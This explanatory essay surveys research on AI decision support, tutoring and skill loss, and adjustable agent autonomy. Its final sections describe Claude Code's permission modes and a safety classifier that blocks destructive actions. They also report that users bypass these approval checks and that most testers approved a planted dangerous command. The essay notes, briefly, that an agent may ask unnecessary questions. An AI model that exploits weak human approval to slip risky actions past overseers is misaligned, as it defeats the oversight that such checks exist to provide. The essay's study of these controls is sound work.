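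A language model solves the second problem, since it has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang and colleagues hoped it would also solve the first by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints". But they told GPT-3.5 which side to take, and the participants knew that a devil's advocate was in the chat, where a red skull marked its messages. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identifies 17 roles that designers assign to language models and finds, on clinical cases, that the choice of role can change the model's output and the resulting decision.

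If a tool objects to every decision, the loan officer can't learn anything from the fact that it objected. Only the content of the objection can help her, and she may soon get used to the objections and stop reading them. A critic that objected only when it found a problem would be more informative. Córdova and colleagues' threshold partly achieves this, but their devil's advocate was triggered by quick agreement in the group, which is only loosely related to being wrong.

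An AI that dissents may help someone who already disagrees with the group, even if people discount what it says. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* studied groups with unequal power, and one junior member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

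### A critic who is too persuasive

Objections can also talk people out of correct decisions. Suppose the officer decides ten files on her own, gets eight right, and the AI then objects to all ten. If the objections change her mind on one file in four, regardless of whether she was right, she will on average reverse two correct decisions and fix only half of a wrong one. For the gains to match the losses, the objections must be four times as likely to change her mind when she is wrong as when she is right. The more accurate she is on her own, the higher that ratio has to be. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI that criticizes a clinician's treatment plans.

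Some evidence suggests that fluent arguments don't help people much in telling true claims from false ones. The MIT Media Lab reports a study in which deceptive explanations from an AI could strengthen belief in misinformation. In some cases, people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by them. Logical flaws in an explanation could help people notice the deception.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. People who answered questions after discussing them with a language model moved towards the model's initial guess less often when that guess was wrong than when it was right. The paper gives several likely reasons: participants already knew a little about the subjects, the model sometimes argued for the right answer despite its own wrong guess, and some people drew out useful information by probing. An AI critic needs this kind of difference,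 but how large it must be depends on how often the user was already right.

### Evidence for and against each answer

Evaluative AI is decision support that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed it as an alternative to recommendations and forcing functions. He argues that the system should help people test the hypotheses they are already considering, and that this would reduce overreliance and underreliance.

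Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever and a cough and suspects influenza. She selects it, and the system lists the findings for and against it. A crackling sound in one lung counts against it, so she selects pneumonia and looks at the evidence for that. The system lists the patient's fast heartbeat in favour of pneumonia, but she ignores it because she knows he has just run up the stairs. She then compares the diagnoses and decides, without the system ever indicating which is most likely.

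Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this with a measure called weight of evidence:

**Weight of a finding** = log (how common it is among patients with the disease ÷ how common it is among patients without it)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crackling occurs in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, making it six times as common with pneumonia. Muscle aches occur in 30% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without it, making them half as common. The weights are logarithms of these ratios, so adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios, and 6 × ½ = 3. If the chance of pneumonia was initially 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the two findings raise the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. This assumes that the findings are independent once the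 diagnosis is known, which real symptoms often aren't.

Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices so that lay people could take part. In their main experiment, 302 participants saw six features of each of 12 houses and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The model was right about six houses and wrong about six. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence, so had to guess which price it referred to. The third group, the evaluative one, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

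| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence without its prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People get a better Brier score when they are confident in right answers and unsure of wrong ones. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two groups and took about the same time. Hiding the prediction but leaving its evidence on the screen clearly worked worst. In a separate group of 95 people who explained their choices in writing, those with evidence for every price used the evidence most. Those with a hidden prediction often relied on what they already knew about houses.

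Compared with a plain prediction, the evaluative design reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. As with forcing, whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong. Even if everyone the design kept from following a wrong prediction picked the right price, it would produce more right answers only if the model were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With three prices to choose from, some of those people surely picked another wrong one, so the actual threshold is higher.

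Users can still infer a verdict that the interface leaves out. When all options start out equally likely, the model's prediction is the one with the greatest total weight of evidence, so anyone who adds up the positive and negative evidence will arrive at the recommendation the designers withheld. In one case, all the participants chose "medium" although the house was expensive, because the evidence for "medium" was entirely positive and the evidence for "high" was strongly negative. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and regard it as an unsolved problem.

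When the evidence was mixed, though, several participants noticed that two prices had nearly equal support, which a single prediction would have concealed, and turned to the features they considered most important. Le and colleagues caution that they used one set of houses and only three options, and that experts may use such a tool differently.

### Choosing from a shortlist

A system can also rule out some answers and let the person choose among the rest. A prediction set is the smallest set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. Suppose a hospital wants that probability to be 90%, and the system considers four diagnoses for each of three patients.

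| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 93% | 55% | 30% |
| Covid | 4% | 25% | 27% |
| Pneumonia | 2% | 14% | 23% |
| Bronchitis | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| **What the doctor sees** | Influenza | Influenza, Covid, pneumonia | All four |

The system adds diagnoses, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least 90%. For Patient B, influenza and Covid total only 80%, so it adds pneumonia, which brings the total to 94%. The size of the set shows the doctor how uncertain the system is. For Patient A, the set contains only one diagnosis, so the doctor still gets a verdict.

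A model's percentages are often overconfident, so designers usually correct for this with a method called conformal prediction. It uses past patients with known diagnoses to adjust the cut-off until the sets contain the right answer at a target rate, such as 90%. That rate is an average across similar patients. A particular patient's set may not have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, and sets for an unusual kind of patient may miss it much more often.

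Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested prediction sets in a large experiment with human participants. People did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also pick an answer outside it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from removing choices, which complicates the argument that offering options preserves agency. People restricted to the set still exercise judgment within it, but they can't give the right answer if the set leaves it out.

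Whether a shortlist helps at all depends on where the person's preferences among its items come from. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this with a mathematical model in which an algorithm ranks items and shows its top few to a person, who picks the one she ranks highest. Both make mistakes, but the probability of any ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, and falls faster for a more accurate ranker.

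When an algorithm shortlists two items and an equally accurate person ranks them independently, the person and algorithm together are always more likely to find the best item than either would be alone. Under complete anchoring, the person takes the algorithm's order as the truth, and her own ranking is an imperfect copy of it. She is then less likely to find the best item than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is and however long the shortlist.

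A simple example shows why. Suppose the algorithm's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 25% of the time.

- **Independent:** A doctor who relies on her own knowledge of the patient picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time when it is one of the two. She is right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases, compared with 60% for the algorithm.
- **Anchored:** Another doctor takes the first choice 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, with no regard to which is correct. He is right in 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 53% of cases.

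The second doctor sometimes departs from the algorithm, but he is no more likely to do so when it is wrong than when it is right. On average, his departures make the answer worse, even though they make him look as if he is exercising judgment.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The person can't choose anything outside the shortlist, and she and the algorithm can't explain their reasons to each other. The theorem also assumes complete anchoring, which means that she ignores her own knowledge, as few doctors would. Donahue and colleagues therefore simulated partial anchoring with five items. The person and algorithm together could still beat the algorithm alone when anchoring was weak or the list was short, but in other cases the best shortlist had only one item, which amounts to letting the algorithm decide.

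Independence doesn't guarantee that a shortlist helps, either. With three items and two on the list, a person can gain from working with a moderately less accurate algorithm, but an algorithm gains from working with a less accurate person only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the person ranks all three items correctly just under half the time and the algorithm does so about 54% of the time, the algorithm does at least as well alone.

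A designer can reduce the influence of the algorithm's ranking by listing the options alphabetically. Reordering wouldn't be enough for a chatbot that shows several answers to the same question side by side. Donahue and colleagues' favourable result requires a person and an algorithm whose mistakes are independent, and answers from one model may well share a mistake. If three answers all diagnose influenza, the doctor shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. If they disagree, she at least knows that the model could have answered differently, and she can look for a clinical finding that distinguishes between the diagnoses.

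## Building the user's own skill: boosts, nudges and coaching assistants

Software that shows a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis may improve her decisions while she uses it. When it is unavailable, she may be no better at recognizing pneumonia than she was before she started using it. Some designers would count that as a failure because they want a tool to leave its users more capable. They draw on a distinction from public policy between nudges and boosts.

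### Steering people or teaching them

A nudge is a change to how choices are presented that steers behaviour without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in 2008, added that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. The standard example is a pension plan that enrols employees unless they opt out. Many employees do nothing and so end up saving.

A boost is an intervention that builds a skill the person can use after the intervention ends. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) traces nudges and boosts to different views of the mind. Nudges grew out of research on systematic errors in human reasoning, and they often make use of a weakness, as the pension plan does with inertia. Boosts rest on the assumption that people can learn to decide better, often with simple rules. Learning a skill requires the person's cooperation, whereas a default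 can work on someone who never notices it.

Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, give a medical example. Suppose 10% of the walk-in patients at a clinic have sepsis, and a certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A patient with the symptoms then has a 47% chance of having sepsis, though it is easy to mistake the chance for 80%. The correct answer is easier to see with 100 imaginary patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine show them too. So eight of the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis.

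A clinic that prints its statistics as counts of patients gives doctors a short-term boost, which helps only with those statistics. A long-term boost would teach doctors to convert any percentage into counts themselves. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach this skill, and the people they taught were just as good at it 15 weeks later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose distinguishing boosts from nudges by removing the intervention and leaving everything else unchanged. If people go back to what they did before, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. They note that a nudge that lasts for years can also create a lasting habit.

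Defenders of nudging can reply that teaching is slow and reaches motivated people first, whereas a default takes effect at once, costs little and works on people with no interest in the subject. Herzog and Hertwig concede that a boost is unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to learn it, that the effort of getting started could shut out people with less education, and that very few studies have checked whether the effects of boosts last. But some boosts take only minutes, and a nudge helps people only if its designer shares their goals.

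Sunstein disputes the boundary between nudges and boosts. He argues that some of the best nudges are boosts, since reminders, warnings and well-designed labels help people deliberate. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these overlap with short-term boosts, but object that a label helps only where somebody has provided one, while a person who understands risk can also make sense of a drug company's promotional leaflet.

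### Two versions of a writing assistant

Suppose the loan officer uses an AI writing assistant for the memo explaining each decision, and she keeps mistaking seasonal dips for signs of a failing business. The bank could fix this in two ways.

| | Nudge version | Boost version |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Adds a comparison with the same month last year to every memo, unless she deletes it | Teaches her to make the comparison, points out what she missed, and helps less as she improves |
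| Why it should work | People seldom bother to change a default | She learns a rule that she can apply to any file |
| What she has to contribute | Almost nothing | Time, attention and some wish to improve |
| What happens when the bank removes it | Seasonal dips start to mislead her again | She goes on making the comparison |

The nudge version would probably improve more memos in the first week, and a bank whose loan officers leave after a year might reasonably use only that. The boost version is more useful when the assistant compares the wrong months and somebody has to notice the mistake.

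A forced pause may be neither a nudge nor a boost. In Buçinca and colleagues' "wait" design, people could not skip the 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appeared, whereas a nudge should be easy to avoid. The pause also gave them no method for checking the suggestion. If they went back to accepting advice immediately once the delay was removed, the pause would not have built a lasting skill, even if it had helped them catch many mistakes.

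Pauses that people impose on themselves are harder to classify. The phone app one sec adds the kind of delay described earlier, but only to apps the user chooses. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks, people opened those apps 57% less and were more satisfied with their use of social media. They count this as a boost through "self-nudging", because people learn to arrange their own surroundings. But these people still had one sec, so the 57% drop doesn't show that they could resist without it, and perhaps the only skill they gained was knowing that a delay helps.

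In Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence and the friction paradox*, Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, applies much the same idea to friction in general. He would keep effort that builds something in the person making it and remove the rest. By that standard, a founder should write her own pitch to investors but gains nothing from weeks of chasing licences.

### Taking the AI away

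To find out whether a design builds skill, researchers have to test users later, without the AI. Results with the AI depend on both the user's ability and the tool's, so they can improve even while the user's own ability declines. Companies can't measure that ability from usage records alone, because those only cover what people do with the tool.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers. A third group practised without AI, and all three then took an exam without it.

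| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam, those with GPT Base would average about 44 in practice and 50 in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor about 68 and 60. A school that looked only at the practice grades would conclude that both chatbots worked well.

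Bastani and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of giving hints instead of answers from the effect of giving more accurate help. GPT Tutor was less willing to give answers, but it was also less likely to mislead students, because the researchers had put the correct solution to each problem into its instructions. The usual reading, that hints protected learning and answers damaged it, leaves out this second difference. The researchers found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", and according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they copied even its wrong answers without understanding them. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should have reduced one source of harm, but students can still copy answers just as easily.

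GPT Tutor wasn't a boost either. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised on their own. The hints prevented most of the damage that the ordinary chatbot did, but they added no measurable skill, even though students did far better during practice. The exam also came soon after the practice, so it gives little evidence of what either group remembered a month later.

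PsyPost adds that students with GPT Base did not feel that they had learned less, although their exam results were worse. This makes it risky to let students choose the tool, because they can't reliably judge from their own sense of progress when to switch.

### Programmers learning a new tool

School students might copy answers because they don't care about the exercise. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something they could plausibly need at work. All 52 participants used Python regularly, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years, but they had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

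Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and would write a full, correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, which programmers need to supervise AI-written code. The quiz did not ask them to write code, because anyone can look up syntax.

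The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. That gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, though InfoQ (2026) describes it as "17% lower". The relative fall was therefore larger than the 17% fall in the Turkish exam. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

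The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes on average against 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Participants who handed over the whole task were somewhat faster but learned less about the library.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the ways people used the assistant into six patterns. In three of them, people stayed mentally involved, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%:

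- asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves
- asking for code and an explanation together
- getting the code first, then asking questions until they understood it

In the other three, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Some participants had the assistant write everything, some started on their own but relied on it more and more, and some kept asking it to find and fix their errors.

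The first list is weak evidence for how learners should use an assistant, because people chose their own way of using it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny, with 26 people divided among six patterns, or about four in each. A trial that randomly told some programmers to ask only conceptual questions would be a much better test of whether the habit itself helps.

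Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, when they had used Trio for at most 35 minutes. A programmer who uses the library every day for a month might catch up, or she might keep delegating and fall further behind. Participants also had to work as fast as they could, as people do in many workplaces, and this probably encouraged delegation.

### Assistants built to teach

Coaching assistants look better when compared with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who got none improved by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced gains that were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT's help. The help consisted of worked solutions, so showing people an answer doesn't necessarily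 stop them learning from it. What they do with the answer afterwards probably matters more, as it seemed to for the programmers who got their code first and then asked about it.

The Turkish students without AI could still use ordinary classroom resources, which may be why students with GPT Tutor did no better than them in the exam. It is easier to show that a tutor helps when the comparison group has no resources at all.

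In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, judging by tests right after each lesson. An average school might not see the same result, because Harvard is highly selective and the teaching staff had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to work from.

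Google and the education company Eedi ran another trial in 2025, with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message from LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, before a pupil saw it. Pupils whose tutors used LearnLM solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. This measures skill more directly than a practice score does, because the pupils had to apply what they had learned to something new. But the trial was small, Google was testing its own model, and pupils never used the model without supervision.

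*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) is relevant to the complaint that boosts reach motivated people first, because it studied disadvantaged students who were doing badly at school. They received online mentoring that included an AI, which was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The paper concludes that such an AI can help students manage their own learning, and that its value may depend less on the model than on the teaching and rules around it. This is encouraging, but the AI was only one part of the mentoring programme, so it should not get credit for all of the programme's results.

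### Study modes and how to leave them

In 2025, the makers of the big general chatbots began to offer coaching as a setting. OpenAI's Study Mode asks what the student already knows, gives hints, and checks her understanding before moving on. OpenAI wrote special instructions for the model to make it do this, with advice from teachers and learning researchers. The company warned at launch that the model's behaviour could be inconsistent between conversations.

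Anthropic's learning mode for Claude similarly asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them. A version for programmers leaves small pieces of the code for the user to write, which preserves some of the practice that Shen and Tamkin's participants gave up. Google's Guided Learning, in Gemini, builds on LearnLM and breaks a subject into steps with diagrams, videos and quizzes.

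All three companies present these modes as a way to understand a subject and not just get an answer. The design is plausible, and GPT Tutor is similar enough that its results are relevant. But they support a more modest claim, that a chatbot can avoid the harm of giving answers by giving hints instead. The trials of GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor also didn't test the commercial products directly. The people running them chose the problems and supplied the solutions in advance, while a student can ask Study Mode anything.

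The commercial modes also let students avoid the hints. A student can turn Study Mode off in the middle of a conversation or paste the problem into an ordinary chat. The Turkish trial measured the effect of hints on students who could not switch from GPT Tutor to GPT Base.

Suppose, as before, that students average 60 in the exam with a hint-giving tutor and 50 with an ordinary chatbot. If 70% of those offered the tutor leave it for the ordinary chatbot, and each of them loses the full ten points, the average falls to 53. The real average could be higher, because some students would leave only after a serious attempt, or lower, if the ones who leave are the ones who most need the practice. A company that evaluated its study mode only on students who stayed in it would miss this drop, and its results would mostly reflect how motivated those students were.

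A fair trial would therefore offer the mode to a random half of the students and let them leave it whenever they liked. Some weeks later, it would test all the students without AI and count each one in their original half, even if they had left the mode. Comparing the result with that of a version students could not leave would show how much of the benefit is lost by letting them leave.

Removing the opt-out would be hard to reconcile with the idea of a boost, which people are free to refuse. One compromise is to let the student restrict herself in advance, as users of the app one sec do. On Sunday, when she wants to pass the exam, she could lock her chatbot into giving only hints, so that it still won't give her the answer on Thursday night. She would have to want the restriction enough to set it up, and she could still open another company's chatbot.

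## Letting users set how much the AI does on its own

A student who locks her chatbot into giving only hints has decided in advance how much help she will accept. Advocates of adjustable autonomy want users to be able to make a similar choice about everything an AI tool does and change it as they work.

On this view, people exercise agency more by choosing which steps to hand over, and being able to take them back, than by thinking through every step. The loan officer still controls her work when an assistant collects the bakery's bank statements, and she gains an hour to interview the owner, where her judgment matters more. A forced pause on every file looks worse because the designer then decides where her attention goes. If she has good reason to study three files out of 40 and move quickly through the rest, an interface that respects her agency lets her do so.

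### Direct control or delegation

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated how much users should delegate. Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and users narrowed them down with sliders. He cared most about responsibility, arguing that people can answer for the decisions they make with a display if they understand it and can predict what it will do.

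He also showed a chart of how long each of 4,700 young offenders had waited for a decision. Some odd lines turned out to represent groups arrested in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences and act while the user does something else. One of her agents sold second-hand goods, and its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. She thought the web was too large and disorderly to navigate with sliders, and that some tasks aren't worth doing yourself even with a perfect interface. She would rather leave her car to a mechanic, and give up control over the details, than learn to fix the engine. When critics said that agents make people dumb, she conceded that she would never learn about cars but said she wanted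 to learn about other things.

Maes's example of the mechanic makes delegation look easy because she can tell whether the repair worked by starting the car. The loan officer has no such quick way to check a loan decision. To take a step back from the AI, the officer also needs to know how to do it herself, and relying on the AI may keep her from learning. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers learned less about a new tool when they had AI help.

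Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than their title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted hidden automation, such as an engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture, as long as the driver can predict what the pedal does. Maes deliberately chose tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, so an agent that can delete a programmer's files needs a stronger defence than hers.

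### When to act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the user or the system may take the next step, based on rules for comparing the value of acting, asking and waiting. His 12 principles include letting users start or stop a service directly, asking when the user's goal is unclear, and doing less when unsure.

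Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. Suppose these options have the following values, where *p* is the probability that she wants help:

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
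| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p* |

Waiting is still worth 0.4 when she wants help, because she can open the calendar herself. Asking always takes a little of her attention. The expected value of each option is the average of its values in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The system should choose the option with the highest expected value.

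- Acting beats asking when *p* is above 0.8.
- Asking beats waiting when 0.8 is more than 1 − 0.6*p*, which means when *p* is above one third.

The system should therefore wait when *p* is below one third, ask when it is between one third and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the system couldn't ask, it should act when *p* is more than 1 − 0.6*p*, which means above 0.625.

Now suppose she is concentrating on something else, so a question is worth only 0.7. The range for asking shrinks from both ends, to between 0.5 and 0.7. If the value of a question falls to 0.625, the range disappears, and the system should either act or wait.

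When mistakes do more harm, the system should ask over a wider range of probabilities. If an unwanted action deletes files and is worth −4, the expected value of acting becomes 5*p* − 4. If asking is again worth 0.8, the system should keep asking until it is 96% sure. Using one threshold for all actions would therefore be a poor design, even for a single user.

LookOut let users enter these values or set the two thresholds directly. They could also keep it in manual mode and have it display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, so they could see how good its guesses were before letting it act on them.

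The rule works only as well as the system's estimate of *p*, and it concerns only what the user wants. If a loan officer wants the model to decide for her, *p* is close to 1 and the system should act. Doing so would respect her agency, but it would also give her the kind of answer that people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted without checking.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, long before the 1997 debate, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale from full manual control to full automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers all the options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first and tells the person less about it at each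 level. At level 10, it decides and acts without involving the person at all.

A single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Suppose two banks each automate two of them:

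| Function | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software | Loan officer |
| Analysing it | Software | Loan officer |
| Choosing what to do | Loan officer | Software |
| Carrying it out | Loan officer | Software |

A score for the overall amount of automation would be the same for both banks, even though the officer at the first bank decides who gets a loan and the officer at the second prepares files for a decision she doesn't make. The software's mistakes can still affect the first officer's decisions. If it leaves the roadworks outside the bakery out of the file, she may make a careful decision based on incomplete information.

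Shneiderman has since objected that a single scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control. An autofocus camera, for instance, does the focusing so that the photographer can concentrate on the picture. The photographer still has to understand how the camera focuses, however. At one of the 1997 debates, a colleague borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on a narrow area in the centre, and nearly all the photographs were unusable.

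Who changes the level of automation also matters. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes adaptive automation, which reassigns functions between people and machines in real time to manage workload. This could help an overloaded loan officer, but if the software starts approving small loans because she is busy, she hasn't decided to hand them over.

### Five roles for the user

AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper's five levels describe the user's role, and it illustrates them with a request for research on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

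| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports on request | Directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks | Edits the plan or takes over a task |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments, pauses it or requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
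| Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs or switches it off |

If agency depends on users being able to take back steps from the AI, the important boundary is between the user's roles as collaborator and consultant. A consultant may be able to ask the agent for changes but have no direct way to take over. An adjustable setting could fix this by letting the user become a collaborator again partway through the task.

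Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before each action. Their proposed test doesn't fully separate the two. Evaluators would start with no user involvement and add more until the agent reached a pass mark. Giving an agent a better model and changing nothing else would let it pass with less help, and so raise its autonomy level, unless its design made it stop for approval.

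*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. This again has the problem of a single scale, because it groups people who approve an agent's plan with people who approve each of its commands, though they make very different decisions.

### Settings on current agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before each action. Users could write rules that let particular commands run without asking, or bypass all permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an option in between. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in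 a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had set a different default. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has comparable modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer, at the collaborator level.

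Many users will keep the company's default setting, as people often do with pension plans. Employers can also choose the default, and the health company Garner Health chose auto mode for all 550 of its employees. The argument that adjustable autonomy gives users agency is weaker when someone else chooses the setting.

### How people change the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on what users do with this choice. The data come from a period when Claude Code still required manual approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

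Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the rate, but 91% of turns are still uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those needed an interruption. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt in each turn.

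Only some interruptions are corrections. In a sample of users in general, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

The comparison may not show individuals changing their habits either. It included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it. Anthropic also notes that some of the shift may come from users replacing a default they never wanted.

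The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Asking more on harder tasks is roughly consistent with Horvitz's rule, if those tasks leave the agent less sure of what the user wants. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

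By mid-2026, many people had gone further than auto-approving some of their sessions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Their role was to approve or reject in both cases, but they were far more willing to refuse when deciding what the agent should do than when deciding on a single command. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to distinguish between functions in this way.

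### Trust or fatigue

Users who turn off approval may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may be tired of its questions. Horvitz's rule shows why we can't tell which from the setting alone. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user wants a particular command to run. If asking first is worth 0.8, the agent should ask. It should act without asking if a good record raises the probability to 85%, or if the probability stays at 70% but the user is so tired of questions that asking is worth only 0.65.

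Users could plausibly tire of the prompts, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to a later Anthropic report. Still, a tired user isn't necessarily wrong to turn the prompts off, because they protect nothing if she no longer reads them.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor plant a dangerous command among the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, who could not cause any damage by approving it. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

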